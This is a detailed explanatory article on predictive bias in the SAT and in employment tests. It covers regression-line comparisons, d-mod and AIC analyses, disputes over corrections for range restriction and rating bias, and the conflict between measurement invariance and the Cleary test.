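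Their more careful formal analysis found that 13 of 15 coefficients varied across cohorts more than chance would explain. Chance and differences in the make-up of the cohorts, such as the proportion of minority students and the spread of scores, accounted for about two-thirds or more of the variance in each. The largest unexplained share was 34 per cent, for the high-school grade slope in the Black-White comparison. Nobody can tell from these data what distinguishes the colleges with large gaps, because the College Board published nothing about the colleges' grading, support programmes or admissions policies. Aguinis and colleagues asked it and other test publishers to release such information.

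### Women's grades

The most consistent predictive bias in the data is against women. Their regression line was on average 0.15 grade points higher than men's, and this gap varied so little between cohorts that it probably has the same direction at nearly every college.

A gap of 0.15 grade points is large compared with what the SAT adds to a prediction. With high-school grades held equal, 10 more points on each of the three SAT sections raised a man's predicted grades by about 0.025. A man would have needed about 60 more points on every section, each scored from 200 to 800, than a woman with the same high-school grades to match her expected college grades. A college that predicted everyone's grades from the men's line and admitted the students with the highest predictions would turn away women who would have earned better grades than some of the men it admitted.

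Slopes differ in these samples too. The slopes for SAT reading and mathematics were about 40 per cent steeper for women than for men, so the underprediction is worse for women with high scores. Women who scored 100 points above average on both sections would have a gap of about 0.20 instead of 0.15. The slope for high-school grades was slightly shallower for women, which reduces the underprediction for women with high grades.

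The College Board has since changed the exam, and the pattern survived. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, studied 223,858 students at 171 colleges who had taken the version introduced in 2016. They predicted everybody's grades from a common line at each college and averaged the errors for each group. The errors are in grade points, and a plus sign means underprediction:

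| Group | SAT only | High-school grades only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Men | -0.16 | -0.08 | -0.11 |
| Black students | -0.13 | -0.18 | -0.10 |
| Hispanic students | -0.04 | -0.10 | -0.05 |
| White students | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Asian students | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |

These errors are smaller than the gaps in the 2016 analysis partly because a common line splits each gap between the two groups. For example, the errors here are 0.09 grade points for women and 0.11 for men. Using high-school grades alone would reduce the error for women but increase it for Black and Hispanic students, so a college that dropped the SAT would still have predictive bias. It would overpredict Black students' grades by almost twice as much as it does with both predictors.

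Marini and colleagues judged the errors minor, using a rule of thumb that treats standardised differences below 0.20 as less than a small effect. When both predictors were used, only one group exceeded that limit, the 319 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students. The rule ignores how colleges use the predictions, and an error of 0.09 grade points could decide the outcome for an applicant close to the cutoff.

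Their study also found that a common line overpredicted the grades of students whose parents had no bachelor's degree, by 0.04 to 0.08 grade points. At the most selective colleges, Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, likewise found that test scores did not underpredict the grades of students from less advantaged backgrounds. The 2019 study is still the only report devoted to differential prediction on the College Board's *SAT Validity* page, although the SAT has since moved from paper to computer.

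### Scoring the whole battery

When a college combines an applicant's scores and grades into one prediction, slope differences between groups on individual test sections can cancel out. Suppose that at some college the Black students' slope is steeper than the White students' by 0.0008 for SAT reading and shallower by 0.0008 for SAT writing. Each difference could be statistically significant. But a student who scores 100 points higher on both sections gains 0.08 grade points from one difference and loses 0.08 from the other, and students who are good at reading are usually good at writing. The 2016 analysis would count two slope differences, even though together they cause almost no error in the college's predictions.

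Dahlke and Sackett built on this point in *On the Assessment of Predictive Bias in Selection Systems With Multiple Predictors*. They combined the predictors into one composite score and tested that for bias, which also reduces the omitted variables problem. To measure the bias, they used *d*-mod. The formula appears in psychmeta's *Function for computing parametric dMod effect sizes*, a manual page for statistical software that Dahlke maintains:

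d-mod = (1 ÷ SD) × ∫ f(X) × [(a₁ − a₂) + (b₁ − b₂)X] dX

Here a₁ and b₁ are the intercept and slope of the reference group's line, and a₂ and b₂ are those of the focal group's line. The part in square brackets is the gap between the two lines at a score of X, and f(X) weights it by how common that score is in the focal group. SD is the standard deviation of the criterion in the reference group. A positive *d*-mod means the reference line overpredicts the focal group's performance.

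Because the lines are straight, the average gap is simply the gap at the focal group's average score. The package also calculates an unsigned version, which averages the size of the gap and ignores its direction. The table applies both to a reference line of Y = 0.5X, when focal scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Focal group's line | Signed *d*-mod | Unsigned *d*-mod |
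|---|---|---|
| -0.2 + 0.5X (lower, equal slope) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| -0.2 + 0.7X (lower, steeper) | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 0.7X (steeper, crossing at the average) | 0 | 0.16 |

In the last row, overprediction below the average and underprediction above it cancel out in the signed index, so anyone who uses *d*-mod to look for slope differences needs the unsigned version, and preferably the two regression lines as well.

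Dahlke and Sackett found that the traditional pattern generalises across samples. This fits the 2016 estimates, in which the gap at the average score varied in size but rarely in direction. Their finding is weaker evidence about slopes, because a signed average can be stable across colleges even when the slopes vary considerably.

The College Board funded this work and had also used Sackett as a consultant. The University of Minnesota, where the research took place, reviewed the relationship under its conflict-of-interest policies. Funding is a fair reason to ask for independent checks. The strongest check comes from the critics, Aguinis and colleagues, who published average gaps in the same direction in 2016.

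### The best-fitting model in every cohort

Aguinis and Culpepper replied by asking which type of model fits best, rather than how large the bias is. They returned to the 2013 tables and used the same kind of composite as Dahlke and Sackett, giving equal weight to high-school grades and the three SAT sections. In each cohort they compared three models: a single line for both groups, two parallel lines, and two lines with different slopes and intercepts. The model with different slopes and intercepts fitted best in all 247 Black-White cohorts and all 264 Hispanic-White cohorts (they use the term Latinx). The single line fitted worst in every cohort.

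They measured fit with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard statistic for comparing models:

AIC = n × [ln(2π) + ln(RSS ÷ n) + 1] + 2k

Here n is the number of students, RSS is the sum of the squared prediction errors, and k is the number of quantities the model estimates, which is 3 for the common line, 4 for parallel lines and 5 for lines with different slopes. A lower AIC is better, and the 2k term penalizes complexity. In large samples, AIC approximates how well a model would predict the outcomes of new people. The college analysis did not test predictions on new people, because the published tables contain summary statistics and not individual records.

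An extra term lowers the AIC whenever its estimate is more than about 1.4 times its standard error, whereas the usual significance test requires 1.96 times. If slopes were equal at every college, the model with different slopes would still have a lower AIC than the model with parallel lines in about 16 per cent of cohorts by chance, or about 40 of the 247. This method should therefore favour slope differences more often than a significance test does, but not in every cohort.

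Aguinis and Culpepper's own simulation makes the perfect score hard to believe. They generated data for ten cases with a true reference slope of 0.5, slope differences between -0.069 and 0.278, and a tenth of the people in the focal group. With samples of 1,000, about the size of a typical college cohort, the model with both slope and intercept differences had a clearly lower average AIC only when the slope difference was 0.162 or more. When the slope difference was 0.008, the model with parallel lines fitted best, and they cite that case as evidence that the method can tell the types of bias apart.

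Averages over a thousand simulated samples also don't show how often a single sample would favour parallel lines. At the largest slope difference, 0.278, the standard error in a sample of 1,000 is about 0.105, so parallel lines would have the lower AIC by chance in about one sample in nine. If all 247 cohorts had samples of that size and slope differences that large, parallel lines should have had the lower AIC in about 27 of them. This happened in none of them, even though some were much smaller. Mattern and Patterson had kept cohorts with as few as 15 members of a group. With 15 Black students, the slopes would have to differ by about 0.7, more than the reference slope in the simulation, for the method to favour different slopes nine times in ten.

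The result also doesn't match what Aguinis and colleagues found in the same tables in 2016. Slopes for high-school grades differed significantly between Black and White students in 40 per cent of cohorts, and slopes for the SAT sections differed in far fewer. Slope differences are easier to detect with a composite than with four overlapping predictors, and AIC has a lower threshold than a significance test, so the later analysis should have found them in more cohorts, but hardly in all of them. The intercept results don't match either. Aguinis and colleagues found no significant intercept difference in 59 per cent of Hispanic-White cohorts, yet in the later analysis parallel lines fitted better than a common line in every Hispanic-White cohort.

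Sampling error should have produced some exceptions, so something other than real slope differences probably contributed to the result. The way the composite and its product term were rebuilt from the published tables may be responsible, but that is a guess. The tables are public and Aguinis and Culpepper offer their code on request, so another team could check. Until someone does, the result of 247 out of 247 is weak evidence that slopes differ at every college.

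Even a correct result of this kind would not show that the bias is large. For a given slope difference, the improvement in fit grows with the number of people, while the AIC penalty stays the same. Suppose the reference slope is 0.50 and the focal slope is 0.52, with a tenth of the people in the focal group. With more than about 28,000 people, the model with different slopes would have the lower AIC on average. Yet for an applicant two standard deviations above average, the steeper line would predict a grade only 0.04 standard deviations higher, or about 0.03 grade points.

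Aguinis and Culpepper repeat the 2010 argument that even a small difference matters to an applicant who loses a place because of it. But a model with different slopes and intercepts can fit best even when there is almost no underprediction, as the 2016 averages show. At average SAT scores, the Black students' line is 0.19 lower than the White students' line and rises less steeply with high-school grades, so the two lines meet about 1.4 grade points below the average high-school grade. In the 2017 College Board sample, where that average was 3.67, they would meet at about 2.3. Above that point, the White students' line overpredicts the grades of Black students, and few enrolled students have high-school grades that low.

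## Do cognitive tests overpredict or underpredict job performance?

Employers don't have records like the College Board's, which cover many large groups who took the same test and received comparable grades. Most validation studies also don't report a separate regression line for each group. Researchers can still work out the direction of the prediction error from group averages, which studies report more often.

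### Three quantities

If the groups' slopes are equal, three quantities determine whether a test overpredicts or underpredicts a group's performance:

- dx, the gap between the groups' average test scores, in standard deviations
- dy, the gap between their average performance, in standard deviations
- r, the test's validity in the reference group

Put the reference group's averages at zero and measure everything in standard deviations, so that its regression line is Y = rX. The focal group's average score is -dx, so the line predicts an average performance of -(r × dx). Its actual average is -dy. The error is therefore:

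overprediction = dy - (r × dx)

The test overpredicts if the groups differ more in performance than their scores imply. A negative result means they differ less, so the test underpredicts.

If the focal group scores 1.0 standard deviation lower on the test (dx) and 0.3 lower on job performance (dy), a test with a validity of 0.50 predicts a performance gap of 0.50 and underpredicts the focal group's performance by 0.20. With a validity of 0.25, the predicted gap is 0.25, and the test overpredicts by 0.05. The predicted and actual gaps match when validity equals dy ÷ dx, which is 0.30 here. For a group that scores lower, a more valid test is more likely to underpredict.

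The three figures have to describe the same people and the same measures. Noise in the ratings lowers the validity (r) and the performance gap (dy) by the same factor, so correcting both makes the prediction error larger but never changes its direction. If the ratings in the second case have a reliability of 0.60, the corrected validity is 0.32, the corrected performance gap is 0.39, and the overprediction is 0.06. A researcher who corrected only the validity would compare 0.32 with the uncorrected gap of 0.30 and wrongly report a slight underprediction.

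Hiring can cause a much worse mismatch. Suppose focal applicants score 0.8 lower, both groups have a slope of 0.4, and the focal line is 0.1 lower, so the test overpredicts by 0.1. The performance gap among applicants is 0.42. If the employer hires everyone who scores above the reference group's average, the gap among employees is only about 0.20, because the focal employees had to clear the same cutoff. A researcher who combines that 0.20 with the applicants' score gap and validity will find an *underprediction* of 0.12 (0.20 - 0.40 × 0.80 = -0.12). Using the employees' figures for all three (a validity of 0.25, a score gap of 0.38 and a performance gap of 0.20) gives the correct overprediction of about 0.1.

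### Black workers

Berry and Zhao (2015), in *Addressing Criticisms of Existing Predictive Bias Research*, used this kind of calculation to recheck the claim that cognitive tests overpredict Black workers' performance. They had reason to doubt the earlier evidence because the usual significance test for intercept differences finds too many of them, and because the evidence relied on observed validities, which range restriction and noisy ratings lower. Higher validity pushes the result towards underprediction, so the overprediction in the raw data might have disappeared once researchers estimated the test's validity among applicants.

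Berry and Zhao therefore calculated the intercept difference from meta-analytic estimates they had corrected for these problems. They repeated the calculation for jobs of different complexity, both with and without a slope difference between Black and White workers. In each case, the tests typically overpredicted Black workers' performance.

Figures from other sources suggest why job complexity changes the answer so little. The table uses the score gaps and validities that Roth and colleagues took from earlier meta-analyses to simulate hiring. It assumes a performance gap of 0.4, roughly the figure implied by the review of ratings that the National Research Council's committee relied on.

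| Type of job | Score gap (dx) | Validity (r) | Performance gap implied by scores | Overprediction if the actual gap is 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Medium complexity | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| High complexity | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| All jobs | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | none |

Tests predict performance better in complex jobs, but the score gap among applicants is smaller there, so the two changes nearly cancel. If the validities are already corrected for noisy ratings, the performance gap needs the same correction, which makes the overprediction larger than the table shows.

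The last row uses the score gap across all jobs, which is wider than the gap within any type of job. Multiplying this wider gap by a typical validity shows no overprediction, although there is overprediction within every type of job. For an employer filling one job, the relevant comparison is like one of the first three rows.

Berry and Zhao's approach avoids the faulty significance test, but it uses observed scores, so measurement error in the test still adds to the estimated overprediction. With a validity of 0.31, a score gap of 0.79 and a reliability of 0.85, that error alone would produce an overprediction of about 0.04, a small part of what the table shows.

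The garment workers in *Underprediction of performance for US minorities using cognitive ability measures* are an exception, but they all worked for one employer.

### Hispanic workers

For Hispanic workers, a similar calculation gave the opposite answer. Earlier studies had concluded that tests overpredict their performance. *Revisiting predictive bias of cognitive ability tests against Hispanic American job applicants* (Berry, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) began with an updated meta-analysis of the Hispanic-White gap in job performance. Aguinis and Culpepper report that it covered 305 samples with 9,917 Hispanic and 74,428 White workers. The samples averaged about 33 Hispanic workers each, so chance could easily move one sample's gap by 0.2, but the average over all 305 is fairly precise.

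They then corrected the performance gap for indirect range restriction, which occurs when employers hire on something related to the test, such as an interview, rather than on the test itself. They combined the corrected gap with published estimates of the other quantities to calculate the intercept difference under many conditions, and checked whether slope differences would change the result.

The tests underpredicted Hispanic applicants' performance by a small to moderate amount in most conditions. The average was 0.21 standard deviations, but the size depended on the test's validity and on what else the employer used to select people, and some conditions showed no underprediction. Berry and colleagues concluded that employers could no longer cite a "lack of predictive bias" in support of the tests.

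An average underprediction of 0.21 implies that Hispanic and White workers differ much less in performance than in test scores. The score gap in this analysis was 0.83. With a validity of 0.51, the best-known high estimate, the test would predict a performance gap of 0.42, so the actual gap would have to be about 0.21, half the rough figure for Black workers. With a lower validity, the actual gap would have to be even smaller.

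Christopher Berry and two other psychologists then challenged this result in *Challenging Conclusions About Predictive Bias Against Hispanic Test Takers in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and Berry, 2021; in print 2023). They found 119 GATB validation studies that had measured all three quantities in the same workers. In these studies, the test *overpredicted* Hispanic workers' performance by 0.04 to 0.20, depending on the corrections.

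They gave three reasons for the difference between the papers, and rough arithmetic shows how much some of them could matter.

One is that the earlier analysis used samples that were not comparable. It took the score gap, the performance gap and the validity from separate bodies of research, with different jobs, tests and performance measures. The hiring example and the table for Black workers both show how combining figures this way can hide an overprediction or turn it into an underprediction. In the 119 studies, all three figures came from the same workers.

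Another explanation for the disagreement is that the earlier analysis used the validity for the total sample when it should have used the majority group's. The total-sample correlation also reflects differences between the groups. Suppose validity is 0.25 within each group, the score gap is 0.8, the performance gap is 0.3, and a fifth of the workers are Hispanic. The correlation across all workers is then 0.27. Using it would cut the calculated overprediction from 0.10 to 0.08, so this choice could explain only a little of the disagreement.

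The last is the correction for range restriction. Sackett, Zhang and Berry left their score gap of 0.76 uncorrected because about 83 per cent of their studies were concurrent (done on people already in the job). Replacing 0.76 with 0.83 would change the result by at most 0.04, even at a validity of 0.51. Corrections to validity matter more, since raising it from 0.31 to 0.51 moves the result about 0.16 towards underprediction.

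The two papers' results differ by 0.25 to 0.41, so none of these choices explains the disagreement alone. Much of the rest probably comes from the performance gap, which the earlier analysis took from different samples and then corrected.

The matched studies are better evidence about the workers they cover because they don't rely on the assumption that three literatures describe the same people. However, they all used one test battery from a government programme that ended decades ago, and the low end of their range, 0.04, is close to zero. The evidence of overprediction is therefore weaker for Hispanic workers than for Black workers, although the evidence for an underprediction as large as 0.21 is even weaker.

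### How much did hiring narrow the scores?

The disagreement about corrections is part of a larger dispute over how well selection tests work. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review put the validity of cognitive tests at 0.51. That figure came from GATB studies of medium-complexity jobs, in which the average observed validity was 0.28. Correcting for noisy ratings raised it to 0.36, and correcting for range restriction raised it by another 42 per cent, to 0.51.

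*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, by Sackett, Zhang, Berry and Lievens, rejects the second correction. The employers in the GATB studies had not seen the scores when they hired, so they must have used some other method. The more weakly that method correlates with the test, the less it narrows the spread of test scores. Hiring the top half of applicants on the test itself cuts the standard deviation of scores to 0.60 of its original size, but hiring the top half on an interview that correlates 0.5 with the test cuts it only to 0.92. A correlation of 0.5 was the highest that Sackett and colleagues could find between two different selection methods.

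Schmidt and Hunter's figure assumed that the spread of test scores among employees was 0.67 times the spread among applicants. Sackett and colleagues argue that this would require nearly all the employers to have previously hired on something that correlated at least 0.8 with the GATB. In a later set of 264 GATB studies, the ratio was 0.94. Sackett and colleagues left the validities uncorrected for range restriction and, after adding European studies, estimated a validity of 0.31. They acknowledged having used and taught the old corrections themselves.

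Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, objected that some restriction must have occurred. The only exceptions they allowed were random hiring and cases where "the correlations among all selection procedures used are zero" (quoted by Aguinis and Culpepper). Others doubt that concurrent studies are a special case. A 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues found roughly the same observed validity in concurrent studies as in predictive ones, which test people before they are hired. If scores were much more restricted in predictive studies, one would expect lower validities there.

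Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, replied that they do favour correcting for range restriction when researchers have the necessary data. Meta-analysts usually lack it, because most concurrent studies don't say how the employer chose the workers. The restriction is often small, so leaving it uncorrected understates validity only slightly. They accepted that heavy restriction is possible in the settings Oh and colleagues described, but considered those settings uncommon.

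Both sides are partly right, because zero restriction is certainly wrong as a literal claim and a 42 per cent correction is hard to believe for employers who never used the test. A possible compromise is to estimate the spread of applicants' scores from national data. Sackett and Ostgaard found in 1994 that scores vary about 10 per cent less among applicants for a particular job than across the whole workforce, so a researcher could reduce the national figure by that much and compare the result with the spread among employees.

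Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select on ability even without a test, by looking at education and interviewing, and that people drift into jobs that suit their ability. The first point is a good reason to expect some range restriction. The second is weaker, because sorting that happens before people apply also narrows the spread of ability among applicants, whose performance the employer wants to predict.

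The choice of correction may matter less for predictive bias than the intensity of the dispute suggests, as long as the validity, score gap and performance gap all come from the same workers. If the observed validity is 0.25 and the score gap is 0.76, a 10 per cent correction to validity moves the result by about 0.02, and a 42 per cent correction moves it by 0.08. A full correction would also change the score gap and usually increase the performance gap, which moves the result back towards overprediction.

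These changes can offset one another. Suppose a test correlates 0.3 with performance, focal applicants score 0.8 lower on it, and it overpredicts their performance by 0.10. The employer ignores the test and hires everyone above the reference group's average on an interview. The interview correlates 0.4 with both the test and performance, and focal applicants score 0.4 lower on it. A study of the people hired would find that the test overpredicts the focal group's performance by about 0.08.

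Large corrections make a test look more valid, but unless the performance gap grows as well, they reduce the overprediction that defenders cite as evidence that the test does not harm minority applicants. Kulikowski asks for larger corrections and also writes that there is no robust evidence of underprediction. These positions are easy to reconcile for Black workers but harder for Hispanic workers, whose performance gap appears to be smaller.

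### What happens if the tests are weaker than psychologists thought?

The latest estimates of validity are lower again. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), a meta-analysis by Sackett's group, covers only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average observed validity was 0.16. Correcting for noisy ratings in all the studies, and for range restriction in the predictive ones, raised it to 0.22.

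The table shows what each validity estimate implies, using a Black-White score gap of 0.79, from the 2022 revision of the estimates, and the Hispanic-White gap of 0.83. All three estimates are corrected for noisy ratings, so the table also corrects the Black-White performance gap, which rises from 0.4 to 0.52 if the ratings have a reliability of 0.60.

| Source of the estimate | Validity | Black-White performance gap implied by scores | Overprediction of Black workers if the actual gap is 0.52 | Hispanic-White performance gap implied by scores |
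|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Hunter | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Revised estimate | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Studies from this century | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Lower validity means more overprediction for Black workers. For Hispanic workers, the last column shows the largest possible underprediction unless they outperform White workers. With a validity of 0.22, an underprediction of 0.21 would require Hispanic workers to perform slightly better than White workers on average, despite scoring 0.83 lower on the test.

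These figures are approximate because they mix sources, as the 2019 analysis did, and because the performance gap comes from a review that is decades old. If the gap in ratings has narrowed since then, so has the overprediction. The performance gap is also based mostly on supervisors' ratings, which may be biased.

Validity also varies between jobs. The recent meta-analysis estimated that true validities have a standard deviation of 0.11 around the average of 0.22. If they are normally distributed, 80% lie between about 0.08 and 0.36, and the implied Black-White performance gap ranges from 0.06 to 0.28. The same test could therefore overpredict by very different amounts in two jobs with the same actual performance gap.

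The larger overprediction does not count in the tests' favour. A test with zero validity would predict the same average performance for both groups, so it would overpredict the lower-performing group's performance by the entire performance gap, here 0.52. By the traditional standard, it would be the test most biased in favour of Black applicants. It would still have adverse impact, because that depends on the score gap and not on validity.

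### Other tests and other groups

The same calculation works for selection methods that don't measure cognitive ability. The 2022 revision lists validities and Black-White score gaps for most common methods, though some of the gaps come from employees and not applicants. Multiplying the two gives the performance gap that each method implies on its own:

| Selection method | Validity | Black-White score gap | Performance gap implied by scores |
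|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.22 |
| Assessment centre | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Integrity test | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.19 | -0.07 | -0.01 |

(A work sample is a trial of the job's actual tasks. An assessment centre is a set of exercises, such as role-plays, that trained observers score.)

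If the actual performance gap is 0.52, every method overpredicts Black workers' performance when an employer uses it alone, and the cognitive test overpredicts the least. The conscientiousness questionnaire overpredicts by slightly more than the whole gap, because Black applicants score a little higher on it. The overprediction is again mainly due to omitted variables.

Combining selection methods brings the implied performance gap closer to the actual one. If an employer gives equal weight to a cognitive test and a structured interview that correlate 0.30 with each other, the combined score has a validity of about 0.45 and a Black-White gap of 0.63. It implies a performance gap of 0.29, so the overprediction falls from 0.28 with the cognitive test alone to 0.23. The combined score also predicts performance better than the cognitive test alone and has a smaller Black-White gap, which reduces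 adverse impact.

There is less evidence for other groups. In 2017 Dahlke and Sackett could find good estimates of the Black-White score gap for 38 predictors, but of the Hispanic-White gap for only 18. Validity studies with enough Asian workers to calculate all three quantities are even rarer. The formula shows how results for Asian workers could differ. If a group scores higher than the reference group, its scores predict better performance, and greater validity makes overprediction more likely. A group that scores 0.2 higher on a test with a validity of 0.3, but performs no better, is overpredicted by 0.06.

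When men and women have the same average score, as they may on a general ability test, the average prediction error for women equals the gap in performance, whatever the test's validity. If supervisors rate women 0.1 higher on average, the test underpredicts women's performance by 0.1, and improving its validity won't help. To reduce the error, the employer would have to add a predictor on which women score higher. The college data suggest that high-school grades are one such predictor.

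## What can a comparison of regression lines not show about bias?

Estimates of overprediction so far rely mostly on supervisors' ratings. The Cleary test assumes that both these ratings and the test scores are accurate, although a score may understate one group's ability. Errors in either measure can create a gap between two regression lines or hide one that accurate measures would show.

### Ratings that are too low

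Suppose a test predicts actual performance equally well in both groups, along the line Y = 0.5X, but supervisors rate every focal employee 0.2 standard deviations lower than the work deserves. An analyst who has only the ratings finds parallel lines, with the focal group's line 0.2 lower, and so a group coefficient of -0.2. On the usual reading, the test overpredicts the focal group's performance by 0.2 and so favours that group, but the whole gap comes from the supervisors' ratings.

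The same prejudice can hide a fault in the test. If the test really underpredicted focal performance by 0.2, ratings that were 0.2 too low would pull the focal line down onto the reference line, and the analyst would report no bias. In general:

observed overprediction = true overprediction + amount by which supervisors underrate the focal group

The Cleary test shows only the combined effect of bias in the ratings and real differences in how the test predicts performance. Prejudice also need not lower all ratings equally. If supervisors avoid giving focal employees very high or very low marks, so that their ratings vary only 80 per cent as much as their performance, the focal group's slope falls from 0.5 to 0.4. An analyst would find a slope difference even though the test predicts performance identically in both groups.

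The problem is worst when the same people produce both the scores and the ratings. Suppose managers score focal candidates 0.3 too low in an interview and later rate those they hire 0.15 too low. If the regression slope is 0.5, focal candidates who score 0 but deserved 0.3 perform at 0.15 on average and receive an average rating of 0, the same as reference candidates who score 0. This holds at every score, so the regression lines coincide. But if the two groups are equally good and the employer hires everyone who scores above 0, it hires 50 per cent of reference candidates and 38 per cent of focal candidates.

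### How biased are the ratings?

Supervisors who underrated Black workers by 0.2 would account for all of the intercept gap that measurement error leaves unexplained in the GATB studies.

When the results of Kraiger and Ford's review are converted to standard deviations, White raters placed White workers about 0.36 above Black workers, and Black raters placed Black workers about 0.44 above White workers. If both sets of raters had judged the same people and favoured their own group equally, these figures would imply a performance gap close to zero and a bias of about 0.4 standard deviations. But few of the studies had Black raters, who often judged different people in different jobs than White raters did, so we can't tell from these figures whose ratings were more accurate.

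Objective measures of performance provide a check on ratings. In the review by Ford and colleagues, they correlated with race almost exactly as strongly as ratings did. If supervisors had underrated Black workers by 0.2, the gap in objective measures should have been about half the gap in ratings. This comparison assumes that the two kinds of measure are equally reliable. If ratings had a reliability of 0.52 and objective measures 0.90, the same correlations would be consistent with a rating bias of a little under 0.1. Objective measures can also be unfair, because a salesperson's figures depend on the territory and a machinist's output depends on the machine, and a manager usually assigns both.

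Rotundo and Sackett's comparison of White supervisors with same-race supervisors addresses the question more directly. They found no predictive bias against Black employees, but the height of the lines may have shifted a little. Their two comparisons use the same number of White employees, so the 1,212 Black employees in the smaller one are presumably those whom Black supervisors rated. Near the average score, these employees were rated about 0.05 higher than the common line predicted, while the 6,296 Black employees in the other comparison were rated lower than predicted. Modest bias among White supervisors could explain this pattern, but so could leniency among Black supervisors or a difference in the jobs they oversaw. The 0.05 is also less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance.

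Rating bias may well inflate the overprediction of Black workers' performance, but the evidence doesn't support a bias large enough to explain all of it. College grades, which combine the marks of many instructors, support the same conclusion. The Black-White gap in grades among students with the same record is about as large as the gap in the GATB studies.

### Equal measurement and equal prediction

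Even if the criterion is perfectly fair, identical regression lines don't show that a test measures groups in the same way. In 1997 the psychometrician Roger Millsap showed that a test with measurement invariance, which treats equally able people alike, generally won't give every group the same regression line. As Borsboom (2006) summarises the result in *The Attack of the Psychometricians*, if two groups differ in average ability and their regression lines are identical, the test must measure the groups differently.

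Measurement error can make a test fail the Cleary test even when it treats everyone alike. In the earlier example, a reliability of 0.80 puts the focal line 0.08 below the reference line. The observed slope is 0.4, so marking every focal applicant down by 0.2 would raise the focal line by 0.08 and make the two lines coincide. The test would then pass the Cleary test even though it is unfair to focal applicants.

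The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities. The last column gives a focal applicant's chance of passing if their true ability is exactly at the cutoff and the test marks their group down just enough to make the two regression lines identical. A reference applicant of the same ability has a 50 per cent chance.

| Reliability | Gap between the lines if the test measures both groups equally | Marking-down that makes the lines identical | Focal applicant's chance of passing |
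|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 30% |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 34% |
| 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 39% |
| 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 43% |

Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008) point out in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* that a test developer could remove predictive bias by adding questions that are unfairly hard for the lower-scoring group.

Slopes can differ on a fair test too. If the standard deviation of ability among focal applicants were only 80 per cent of that among reference applicants, the same amount of luck would account for a larger share of the variation in their scores. The test's reliability in that group would be 0.72, and the slope would be 0.36 instead of 0.40.

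Millsap's result assumes that a single ability underlies both the test and the criterion, that both rise in a straight line with it, and that luck on the test is unrelated to luck on the job. The groups must also differ in the average or the spread of that ability, and the test must contain some error. If performance also depends on something else, the conflict can disappear. For example, if focal employees were conscientious enough to perform 0.08 better than equally able colleagues, the two lines would coincide on a fair test.

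Identical regression lines therefore don't show whether a test measures both groups the same way. Millsap and Meredith (1992), in *Inferential conditions in the statistical detection of measurement bias*, had already concluded that analyses of observed scores alone generally can't show whether a test has measurement bias.

### What "no bias was found" means

Psychologists have often read more into the Cleary test. Borsboom's example is Hunter and Schmidt, who wrote in 2000 that "the issue of test bias is scientifically dead" because groups' regression lines hardly ever differed. Borsboom thought Millsap's work implied nearly the opposite, since groups that differ in ability *should* have different regression lines if the test is fair.

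Lee Anna Clark, a psychologist who develops personality measures, defended Hunter and Schmidt in a commentary printed with Borsboom's article. Clark suspected that the conflict matters little in practice, because employers use broad measures and significance tests pick up trivial differences between groups. The table partly supports this, since at a reliability of 0.95 the test has to mark focal applicants down by only 0.04.

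But the relevant reliability is the one among people who apply, which Borsboom and colleagues point out can be much lower than in the general population. Students know roughly which colleges will admit them, so applicants to any one college tend to have similar scores. If a test has a reliability of 0.95 in the general population and the standard deviation of scores is half as large among one college's applicants, the reliability among them is only 0.80.

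The Cleary test is also very insensitive to unfair scoring when a test predicts weakly. Suppose the GATB had marked every Black worker down by half a standard deviation, which is half of the Black-White score gap. With a slope of only about 0.19, that would have raised Black workers' regression line by about 0.1, which is less than the chance error in a study of average size and easy to miss among the other influences on the line. The 72 studies of regression lines could therefore provide little evidence either way about whether the GATB was unfair.

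If an analyst finds no underprediction and trusts the ratings, the employer can say that its predictions aren't systematically too low for focal applicants, but not that equally able applicants get equal test scores. Wicherts and Millsap (2009) make this point in a short article titled *The absence of underprediction does not imply the absence of measurement bias*.

### Which kind of equality matters?

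Borsboom and colleagues think psychologists should define bias in terms of measurement rather than prediction. One of their reasons is that the criterion is partly arbitrary. Someone has to choose what to predict and when to measure it, and a test might be biased when it predicts first-year grades but not when it predicts final grades.

They also observe that the verdict can change if the analyst reverses the regression and predicts test scores from performance. In the running example, the test measures everyone equally. If the analyst predicts performance from scores, the test overpredicts focal employees' performance by 0.08 and appears to favour them slightly. If the analyst predicts scores from performance (with the spread of performance set to 1 in each group), focal employees score 0.6 lower than reference employees who perform just as well, which looks like severe bias against them.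 With a cutoff of 0, half of the reference applicants who would perform exactly at their group's average pass, compared with 27 per cent of focal applicants who would perform equally well.

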